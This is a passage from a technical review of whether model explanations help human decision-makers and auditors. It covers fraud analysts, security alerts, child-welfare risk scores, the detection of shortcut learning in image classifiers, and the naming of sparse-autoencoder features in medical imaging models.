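The simulated analysts did not do significantly better with any explanation than without one, which matches the result for people. LIME's high losses may be due to costlier or harder cases. Each condition used different purchases, and the first column shows that the fraud model lost the most on the LIME batch before anyone saw an explanation.

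The simulation supports only the claim that the explanations added little information about fraud beyond the purchase data and score. This is unsurprising, because a program computes the explanation from the same purchase and model. A person might still benefit from being shown the right field among 112, whereas a simulated analyst reads all of them without effort. The simulated analysts also did not closely imitate real ones. They predicted individual human decisions with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.73, about as well as the original fraud score did.

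### Eight versions of SHAP

A SHAP value depends on what the program substitutes for a missing field, so analysts might do better with a different version. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Their 37 participants reviewed card payments, loan applications and other risk cases 3,735 times, sometimes without an explanation.

No version of the explanations reliably improved accuracy. Three versions clearly raised confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5. The versions that scored well on standard measures such as faithfulness were not the ones people found clearer. These results are stronger evidence against a general benefit than results from three analysts could be, but weaker evidence about domain experts, because only five participants were professional fraud analysts and many of the others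 knew machine learning well. The published results also don't report the effect of explanations separately for cases where the model was wrong.

Chen and Talwalkar (2023), who worked on the second fraud experiment, conclude in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making". A few fraud studies can't justify so broad a conclusion. They had more success with a tool for matching scientific papers to reviewers, which highlighted similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's past work. Participants did better with it than with the model's score alone or with standard explanations. But the tool helped people compare documents and gave no information about the model, and the test used a simplified task with stand-ins for the real users.

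### Security alerts

The most encouraging result comes from computer security. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sort alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms, using AI recommendations. Participants were right 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% with a written reason, and 78% with a statement of what would have changed the recommendation. They were most accurate, at 82%, when they saw the AI's confidence and could choose to see a written reason.

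Each figure covers only 96 decisions, but the gap between 65% and 82% is large. The study had no condition without any explanation, although the confidence-only display is close to showing the prediction alone. But a language model wrote the reasons from a template, so they were not measurements of a model's internals. Rajhans also does not report results separately for wrong recommendations, so the gain could have come from people accepting more of the correct ones.

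*ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an assistant that includes SHAP scores and helps analysts investigate network intrusions. Its experiment compares analysts using the whole assistant with analysts working alone, so the contribution of the scores is unknown. No comparable experiment with intelligence analysts appears to exist.

### Caseworkers and bad data

Child-protection agencies use risk scores to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The scores can be useful without any explanation. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Giving supervisors a score led to more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment of similar size, workers chose to consult a score in at least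 73% of decisions.

A system fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what workers do when such a score is wrong. The county's system fed the model zeros in place of some facts about families, so hotline workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The score was a number from 1 to 20 with no explanation, but the workers also had the details of the call and the original records. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

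Among cases displayed with scores of 11 to 15, workers sent for investigation almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Those choices look sound, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except in the top band.

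The workers were therefore correcting individual cases, perhaps without noticing that anything was wrong with the score. They may have been reacting to something alarming they heard on the phone. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the model's inputs might have exposed the false zeros. But the list might also have led to worse decisions, if workers had trusted it and stopped opening the records.

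*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a study in a Colorado county, gives some support to the first possibility. The researchers showed 13 child-welfare screeners SHAP scores for a similar model. The screeners called the scores helpful in 91.8% of their case reviews, but the study did not measure whether the screeners' decisions improved. Some screeners noticed faults in the data. A few comments pointed out discrepancies between the tool and the written referral, and one screener objected that the tool showed two parents' missing birth dates as a sign of lower risk.

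The discrepancies are weak evidence that such lists expose real errors, because the researchers had paired real referrals with artificial data. The birth dates are a better example, since the screener could doubt that a gap in the records protects a child without understanding the model. But Zytek and colleagues saw no sign of screeners using the explanations to correct the model's logic. Screeners who thought a score was wrong tended to disregard it and move on to the next case.

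## Can people find a hidden shortcut that affects many cases?

If a caseworker disregards a wrong score, the model will still make the same error in other cases. To find the fault in the model, someone has to notice a pattern across many cases, such as a bright patch on the chest drain in 40 of 50 X-rays. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial saw only three cases from a biased model, so they had little chance of spotting a pattern.

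*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so accuracy figures may not reveal them. The search is easier for an auditor who already suspects a particular shortcut. For example, a radiologist who worries about drains can collect X-rays with drains and examine the maps for those images. Without that suspicion, the radiologist has to notice something odd in images that may not contain the cue.

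### Wolves, huskies and snow

Much of the hope that explanations can expose shortcuts comes from a small test in the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

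The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the model labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the model in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the two animals. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

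| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Being asked the same questions again may have prompted some students to look for a trick, and the model's two mistakes were strong clues that it relied on the snow. The students also never judged a sound model, so we don't know whether LIME would have made them suspicious of that too.

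Ribeiro and colleagues ran two less famous experiments with crowd workers who had basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. The workers compared two versions of the classifier for posts about atheism and Christianity. The original scored 94.0% on newsgroup posts but only 57.3% on web pages on the same subjects. The other version, trained after the researchers removed many irrelevant words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. After seeing explanations for a handful of documents, workers were good at choosing the version that would do better in the real world, even though it had the lower newsgroup score.

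In the other experiment, workers marked words that the model should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Its accuracy on the web pages improved, even though each round took a worker only 3.6 minutes on average. These results are encouraging for people without machine-learning training, but the faults were unusually easy to see, since anyone can tell that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

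The workers also did better when an algorithm chose which documents they saw. The algorithm gives each word an importance score based on its total weight across all the explanations. It then picks documents one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most importance not yet covered, so the reader doesn't see six documents that all illustrate the same cue. This works for text because the same word appears in many documents. Image patches don't recur across photographs in the same way, and Ribeiro and colleagues left images to future work.

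### Dogs on planted backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults in dog-breed classifiers and asked 54 people to judge the classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells such models. For each model, they saw photographs, predicted breeds and attribution maps, then rated whether it was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

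For the shortcut model, the researchers gave each breed its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The maps came from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image.

| Map | Mean rating of the sound model | Mean rating of the shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
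| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants much more firmly rejected a model trained on random labels and one whose last layer the researchers had scrambled, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The paper concludes that people rely on predictions rather than maps to find faulty models.

That conclusion seems too harsh in the case of the shortcut model. With two of the three maps, participants rated this model well below the sound one, and most said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. With Integrated Gradients, however, they rated it slightly higher than the sound model. The study describes no group that judged the models without maps, so the photographs may have caused some of the suspicion. For example, a tester who sees a Newfoundland on sand dunes may wonder about the background even without a map.

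### Known and unknown shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a control group and tested how much it helps to know what to look for. Their 200 participants also rated dog-breed models. About half were researchers, practitioners or others very familiar with machine learning, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and gave the others no warning.

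Some participants saw only predictions, and others also saw SmoothGrad maps. A third display used TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with example images. The last used influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Display | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
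|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV was the only display that led people to reject the shortcut model, and it did so only when they had been warned. The paper therefore calls all the methods ineffective for unknown shortcuts. But SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the unwarned participants' median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3 without lowering that of the sound model. This is a real but small benefit, since a rating of 3 means the participant is undecided.

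The warning also lowered the median rating of the sound model from 4 to 3, both among people who saw only predictions and among those who used TCAV. Telling auditors that something may be wrong can make them distrust a model that has nothing wrong with it.

The paper's X-ray experiments show why unknown shortcuts are so hard to find. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children in one age group, so that a model could learn to use the tag instead of the bones. An auditor using heatmaps has to open a tagged X-ray and request the map for that age group to discover the shortcut. With TCAV, the auditor has to think of testing "hospital tag" as a concept, because the scores for ordinary clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, showed no detectable difference between the faulty model and a sound one. With influence functions, the auditor has to start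 from a tagged image and notice that the most influential training images also have tags.

Domain experts could help here, because a radiologist knows which tags, tubes and scanners vary between hospitals and can suggest what to test. But the experiment did not measure whether such knowledge helps, since the participants judged dogs.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to score explanation methods on this task. A good score would show that an explanation contains signs of the shortcut. An audit can't succeed without those signs, but a person would still have to recognise them, usually without a shortcut-free version of the same model for comparison.

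### False alarms on sound models

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) also checked whether maps highlight a tag that the model does not use. They first confirmed which models used the tag by adding it to images. This had to switch a faulty model's answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and a sound model's less than 10% of the time. They then compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On their similarity scale, scores of 0.5 to 0.7 are moderate and those above 0.75 are high.

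| Map | Hand X-rays, model uses the tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores it | Dogs, model uses the tag | Dogs, model ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps highlighted the tag about as strongly for the sound model, which didn't use it, as for the faulty model, which did. With plain gradients, the sound model's maps matched the tag better than the faulty model's. A highlighted tag in these photographs would therefore have given an auditor almost no evidence that the model relied on it. The maps differed more clearly on the hand X-rays, but an auditor who had only the sound model might well still have raised a false alarm.

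One likely reason is that a tag stands out from its surroundings. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes from experiments with watermarks and image lightness that explanations depend more on how much a feature stands out than on how useful it is for the task. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or LIME for false alarms, so these figures may not apply to those two methods.

### Shortcuts that leave no visible mark

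The maps did much worse when the planted shortcut was a blurred background. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the faulty model's maps and the ideal map fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. The blur was at least confined to the background, but a difference in brightness or colour may cover the whole image, like the sepia tint that LIME could not explain.

Suppose a skin-cancer model relies on the colour tone of one clinic's camera. The tone is present in every pixel, including those of the lesion, so the heatmap may well cover the lesion and reassure the dermatologist. The map would correctly show where in the image the model got its information, but not that the information was the tone.

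Experts cannot recognise some cues even in a highlighted region. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research in which networks predicted patients' race from several types of medical image, although human experts could not see any sign of it.

### Grouping the heatmaps

A visible shortcut is also easy to miss if it appears in only some of the images. If a cue is present in a fifth of them, a reviewer who opens ten at random has about a 38% chance of seeing it once or not at all. A cluster view deals with this by grouping all the maps first, so the reviewer inspects a few groups instead of thousands of images.

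Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced a method of this kind called spectral relevance analysis. It has five steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class, such as "horse". The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output score backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs to each layer in proportion to their contributions. The pixels' shares add up to the score.
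2. Shrink every map to the same small grid, here 20 × 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Use the pattern of links to decide how many groups there are and which maps belong to each.
5. Have a person inspect the groups and decide whether each one reflects a sound way of recognising the class.

The fourth step uses a matrix L = D − W. W has a 1 wherever two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and the diagonal of D lists how many links each map has. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of separate groups. For example, six maps that form two separate triangles give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with one zero for each triangle. If one link joins the triangles, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The two values before the jump from 0.44 to 3 still indicate two groups. Real maps rarely separate completely, so the method uses such a jump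 to count the groups.

The researchers applied this to a public collection of 9,963 photographs and two models, a neural network and an older type of classifier. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%. But the older classifier's horse maps fell into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. The other two highlighted a copyright tag in a corner, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones.

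About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, from a website of horse photographs. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The heatmaps added information that the photographs alone had not revealed, since clustering the photographs did not separate the tagged ones because the tag covers so few pixels.

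Researchers had already found the tag by examining individual heatmaps, so the neural network's maps for aeroplanes are stronger evidence for cluster views. The network takes square images, so the software had filled the space around each photograph by repeating its edge pixels. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers missed this when they went through the heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand, and noticed it only after clustering. They then confirmed that changing the filling strongly affected the network's output.

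In both cases, the researchers who developed the method inspected the groups themselves. They ran no user study, so their results don't show whether a radiologist would notice a suspicious group or understand what it meant. The method also compares maps position by position, which is probably why one tag produced two groups. A cue that appears in a different place each time might not form a group.

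### What people conclude from a group

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested that last, human step with a related family of tools in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. Slice-discovery tools look for groups of similar images on which a model makes many errors. A person then has to describe what the images have in common, and that description, such as "stop signs in snow", is a hypothesis about where the model fails.

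The participants were 15 computer science students with at least a graduate course or practical experience in machine learning or a related field. Each saw 12 groups of 20 everyday photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some groups came from two slice-discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors. To check each participant's hypotheses about when the model failed, the researchers looked for new photographs that matched the descriptions. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

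| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the student's description, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, while PlaneSpot's advantage over randomly chosen errors could be due to chance. The two tools' groups were equally easy to describe, but the resulting hypotheses were correct much more often with Domino. A group that was easy to describe therefore didn't guarantee a correct hypothesis. Even when at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, only 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the two tools overall.

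This happens because the tools pick out the model's errors. Suppose a model misses 10% of all giraffes, whether or not they are behind a fence. Among 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences, it will miss about 20. A tool that groups those 20 misses together will make fences look like the problem, although the model does no worse with them. The viewer would need to see the other 180 photographs to discover this, and several participants did ask for more images.

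The students also often disagreed. Three of them described each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from the two tools. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. Domain experts might agree more often about medical images, but they wouldn't be able to tell from their knowledge which successes the tool had left out.

Slice discovery can also miss the shortcuts that matter most here. It groups a model's errors, and a shortcut that works throughout the test data may cause very few.

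### Hair, stickers and a patient's sex

Researchers have used clusters to investigate models that infer a patient's sex from magnified photographs of skin. The models did this well on photographs from hospitals that had supplied no training data, with an AUROC of about 0.78. The researchers sorted the photographs into 20 clusters by appearance, then compared 100 random photographs from the cluster with the highest share of patients predicted to be male with 100 from the cluster with the lowest. Hair was much more common in the "male" cluster. When they balanced the training data for hair and repeated the process, they noticed a difference in the small stickers that clinicians use to mark lesions.

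The researchers then tested how much each cue mattered by reweighting the test photographs so that the cue was equally common in both sexes. Hair accounted for about 37% of the models' performance above chance, equivalent to a fall in AUROC from 0.78 to about 0.68. Stickers accounted for almost nothing, partly because only two test photographs had any. Together, the seven cues they suspected, including some they found by other methods, accounted for about 44%, so more than half of the performance above chance remained unexplained.

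The researchers searched for cues themselves, with help from a language model that could view images, and a dermatologist confirmed cues afterwards. The grouping used a separate image network and, from the model under study, only its predictions, so finding the hair cue did not depend on that model's internals.

### From a suspicion to a test

A bright tag or a tidy group only suggests a shortcut, so someone still has to check whether the model uses it. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a simple first test for text classifiers, using examples that contain the suspected cue but have a different label from the one it suggests. If the model predicts the suggested label more often for these examples than for examples without the cue, it may be relying on the cue. The next step is to compare its predictions on altered versions of the text.

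The same idea would work for chest drains. Suppose a model reports a collapsed lung in 60 of 200 X-rays (30%) that show a drain and a healthy lung, but in only 50 of 1,000 (5%) that show neither a drain nor a collapse. That difference would be strong grounds for further tests. A radiologist would be well placed to suggest the comparison and to confirm that the lungs were healthy, without looking at the model's internals.

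Testing matters because a model may not learn a shortcut present in its training data. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers paired each of five target sounds with a particular background sound during training. Four of the models did worse when the background was absent, as expected if they had learned the shortcut. The fifth model, trained with dog sounds paired with a clock sound, showed no significant change.

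Recent medical work involves domain experts in this process but has mostly focused on building tools. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), software picks out unusual images and concepts, and developers and domain experts judge whether these represent a real bias. The software then searches for more images affected by the same bias. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) presents a prototype that lets people test parts of an explanation, and attributes the lack of such testing partly to how hard it is for medical and AI experts to collaborate. Controlled tests in which radiologists or dermatologists search for a shortcut that nobody has described to them are still hard to find.

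*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model instead of an expert to make the judgement. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on an X-ray model's activations and kept the 120 features, out of 12,288, that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without. They told one version of the language model to look for features that mark tubes and drains. They asked another version only whether each feature marks something that is not itself evidence of the disease. A radiologist is better qualified than most people to answer that second question, if the features are clear enough to recognise.

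## Can experts from other fields read a model's learned features?

A radiologist has to work out what a feature responds to before judging whether it marks a disease or a shortcut. The feature is a number that rises for some inputs and stays near zero for others. Researchers make it readable by showing images or passages that raise the number, or by giving it a short name such as "chest tube". In the medical studies from 2025 and 2026 that named features, language models both wrote and checked the names.

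### Drawing what a unit responds to

A unit is a single neuron, a channel of a convolutional layer, or a fixed combination of neurons. Feature visualization draws an image that activates the unit strongly. It works like training in reverse: the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The program starts from random noise, computes how the unit's activation would respond to a small change in each pixel, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. The goal is the image

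x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for image x. R(x) is the regularizer, a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its strength. Without a penalty, the search tends to end in fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but that people can't interpret. A common choice for R is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images.

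Suppose an image has two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the unit's activation is 3x₁ − x₂. With no penalty, the image that maximizes the activation is a white pixel beside a black one, with an activation of 3. If we subtract a penalty of 2(x₁ − x₂)², the best image becomes white beside light grey (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.75), with an activation of 2.25. The penalty has softened the edge, although the unit is the same. A synthetic image shown to a doctor therefore reflects both what the unit responds to and the penalty the researcher chose.

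The alternative is to search real images for those that activate the unit most. A radiologist will find real X-rays easier to read than synthetic patterns, but each X-ray shows many things at once, and the unit may respond to only one of them.

Researchers can test whether people understand a unit by showing them two new images and asking which one activates it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. If people usually choose correctly and agree with each other, the model counts as interpretable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, trace this design to work on image models by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues.

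People can pass this test with the wrong idea of what the unit does. Suppose a unit responds only to chest drains, and 95 of the 100 X-rays that activate it most show both a drain and a collapsed lung. If the comparison images show healthy lungs, a radiologist who thinks the unit detects collapsed lungs will choose correctly in those 95 cases and in about half of the other five, scoring about 97%. To expose the mistake, the test would have to include X-rays of healthy lungs with a drain and of collapsed lungs without one.

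### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

Some units are hard to describe because they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that needs more concepts than it has neurons stores several in the same neurons. This does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. In an influential study of a small language model, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate the mixed concepts.

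Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three things that an X-ray might show. A drain activates the first neuron, fluid activates the second, and a pacemaker activates both in the ratio 3 to 4. Each neuron now responds to two unrelated things, so neither has a simple name. A sparse autoencoder converts the two activations into three separate feature values and then tries to rebuild the activations from them. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, give the standard equations:

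- Encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)
- Decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The list x holds the model's activations, z holds the feature values, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training sets the weights (W) and the offsets (b). The first part of the loss grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The second part is the sum of the feature values, so training favours descriptions that use few features.

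In the example, let b_pre be zero and the activations be (3, 4). For the pacemaker feature, the encoder might multiply the activations by 5/3 and 5/4, add the results and subtract 5, which gives 5 + 5 − 5 = 5. The decoder turns that value back into 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). A drain alone, with activations of (3, 0), would give the pacemaker feature 5 + 0 − 5 = 0, so the feature would be inactive. But a drain and fluid together can also produce (3, 4). With λ = 0.1, the pacemaker description and the drain-and-fluid description compare as follows.

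| Description | Drain | Fluid | Pacemaker | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain and fluid | 3 | 4 | 0 | (3, 4) | 0.7 |
| Pacemaker | 0 | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) | 0.5 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the pacemaker has a smaller total and therefore a lower loss. The sparse autoencoder would indicate a pacemaker even if the patient had a drain and fluid. Real networks have far more neurons, which leaves more room to keep concepts apart, but a compact description still lowers the loss whether or not it fits the patient.

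The sparse autoencoder that Renzulli and colleagues trained turns 512 activations into 8,192 features, each of which still needs a name.

### Who names the features in medicine?

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They extracted 16,384 features from a middle layer. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o named nearly every feature by comparing text samples that activated it with samples that did not. A language model then used the name to predict which of about 200 other samples would activate the feature.

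Only 288 names (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Bouzid and colleagues had withheld the X-rays from GPT-4o because other researchers doubted that it could read them. A name may therefore describe the wording of reports instead of anything in the image. One of the best-scoring features, at 0.93, was the use of "however" in clinical findings.

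Another feature, at 0.96, concerned the placement or removal of chest tubes. This isn't a fault in itself, because a report should mention tubes, but a radiologist worried about shortcuts would want to know whether the feature also makes the model more likely to report a collapsed lung.

Researchers can address questions like this by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes a report, then comparing the new report with the original. For most features that Bouzid and colleagues steered, the report changed mainly in ways unrelated to the feature's name. Even for the feature with the best result, steering changed the intended content and nothing else in only 11.3% of reports. A language model judged these changes too.

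In one case, Bouzid and colleagues strengthened a feature named for notifying someone of findings by telephone. The new report didn't mention a telephone call, but it described a collapsed lung that wasn't in the original report. A radiologist might suspect that the name is wrong, since doctors phone colleagues about urgent findings and the feature could represent urgency. The problem could equally be the steering method or the feature itself, and Bouzid and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

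Renzulli and colleagues used MedGemma, a model that can view images, to name features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from MedCLIP, a model that links chest X-rays to reports. MedGemma named each feature after viewing the X-rays that most activated it. It then used the name to pick out activating images from a balanced set, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Its accuracy was above 70% for 21 distinct names, and the highest was 82%. Only two of MedCLIP's original units passed 70%, but the autoencoder had 16 times as many units.

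MedGemma named one of the 21 features "severe right-sided pneumothorax" with air under the skin and "multiple lines/tubes in place". As in the invented test with drains, the feature might respond only to the tubes. Even then, MedGemma could have matched the name to many of the right images, because the tubes and the disease often appear together. A radiologist could have asked for images that showed one without the other. Renzulli and colleagues acknowledge that medical experts still need to check whether the features are clinically relevant and safe.

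Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used MedGemma to name features of two image models, based on CT and MRI scans. They chose the 100 features per model that were most consistently tied to particular organs. A separate run of MedGemma was given the same images and five possible names for each feature. It ranked the original name first for 83 features of one model and 70 of the other, where guessing would give 20.

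These results are close to a best case. The four wrong names came from other features chosen at random, so many were probably easy to rule out, and the check used the same images that each name was based on. The scans also showed only normal anatomy. A reader could use the features to learn which organ and type of scan a model had detected, but not whether it had recognised a disease for the right reason.

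In pathology, *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) used sparse features without naming them. The researchers wanted to predict whether prostate cancer would return within five years, using images of tissue digitized in different ways. A simple classifier learned to distinguish two of these image sources using 3,840 sparse features. The researchers then set the features it relied on most to zero and trained the relapse predictor on the rest.

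On the two familiar sources, the average AUROC was 0.684 with the original activations and 0.693 with all the sparse features. Removing 256 features raised it to 0.696, so most of the small gain came before any were removed. On four unfamiliar sources, the score rose from 0.614 to 0.622, but only after 3,500 features were removed. The paper leaves review by pathologists to future work.

| Study | Who named the features | Who checked the names | Did anyone use them to catch a wrong output? |
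|---|---|---|---|
| Bouzid and colleagues | GPT-4o, from text alone | A language model | Not tested |
| Renzulli and colleagues | MedGemma | MedGemma | Not tested |
| Wesp and colleagues | MedGemma | A separate run of MedGemma | Not tested |
| Witte and colleagues | Nobody | – | Not tested |

Two earlier projects came closer to an audit. Renzulli and colleagues cite a study that used sparse autoencoders to debug models for melanoma, a skin cancer, and found biases in the data. Witte and colleagues describe ProtoMIL, a method that lets experts identify activations caused by ink or staining and switch them off. Those experts used their knowledge of how tissue slides are made, which a language model might not apply unless prompted.

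### Do the names hold up?

Having a model check feature names takes little effort, but it is useful only if the model's judgments match people's. Paulo and Belrose tested this with features from a small language model. They took four short passages that activated a feature and one that did not, and asked which one did not belong. The test does not require naming the feature, so someone who recognises a pattern but can't put it into words can still answer.

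The human participants were the researchers. Across 56 features, they found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Their accuracy was 78% when the passages activated the feature most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, did well and badly on broadly the same features as the researchers, with a correlation of 0.84.

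This supports using a language model to sort clear features from obscure ones in everyday text. It gives weaker support to the medical studies, because judging whether a patch of lung shows fluid or scarring takes training that participants didn't need for the passages, and a model could make different mistakes than a radiologist.

The intruder test also uses only passages already known to activate the feature, so it cannot show which similar passages fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new passages resembling those that activated a feature, then measured how many of the new passages also activated it. For example, a feature that activates on passages about watermelons should also activate on new passages about watermelons.

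Of 1,347 features with high scores on the usual automated test of interpretability, most responded to more than half of the new passages, but 82 responded to half or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. To rule out bad writing as the cause, people compared the new passages with the originals without knowing which kind they were reading. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

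The test excluded about four fifths of the sampled features because they were rare or stopped responding when the researchers shortened the text, so the failure rate of about 6% among well-scored features may not hold for the excluded ones. Sensitivity also tended to fall as sparse autoencoders grew larger. One known cause is that a specific feature can replace a general one, as when a feature for algebra activates and the feature for mathematics does not.

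A feature that fails to activate can mislead an auditor as much as one with the wrong name. Suppose a feature called "chest drain" is inactive on an X-ray that contains a drain. The radiologist may conclude that the model did not detect the drain, when a narrower feature, such as one for drains on the left side, had activated instead. An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence that a model did not use a cue.

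A name may also fit only some strengths of activation. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found one direction in a language model's activations that steered it towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Naming a sparse feature relies on its direction having one meaning, and this result shows that a direction can have more than one. Hewitt searched for such a direction deliberately, so the result doesn't show that they are common.

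### The argument that neurons were readable all along

Sparse autoencoders add a second network between the expert and the model, and any fault in that network can distort what the expert sees. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the second network may be unnecessary. Cammarata argues in the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition.

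Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of that evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and a colleague, Chris Olah, found that a car feature in the early image model seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now argues that no later part of the network uses that combination, and that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape found in both. When Cammarata retrained the early image model with later improvements to its architecture, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

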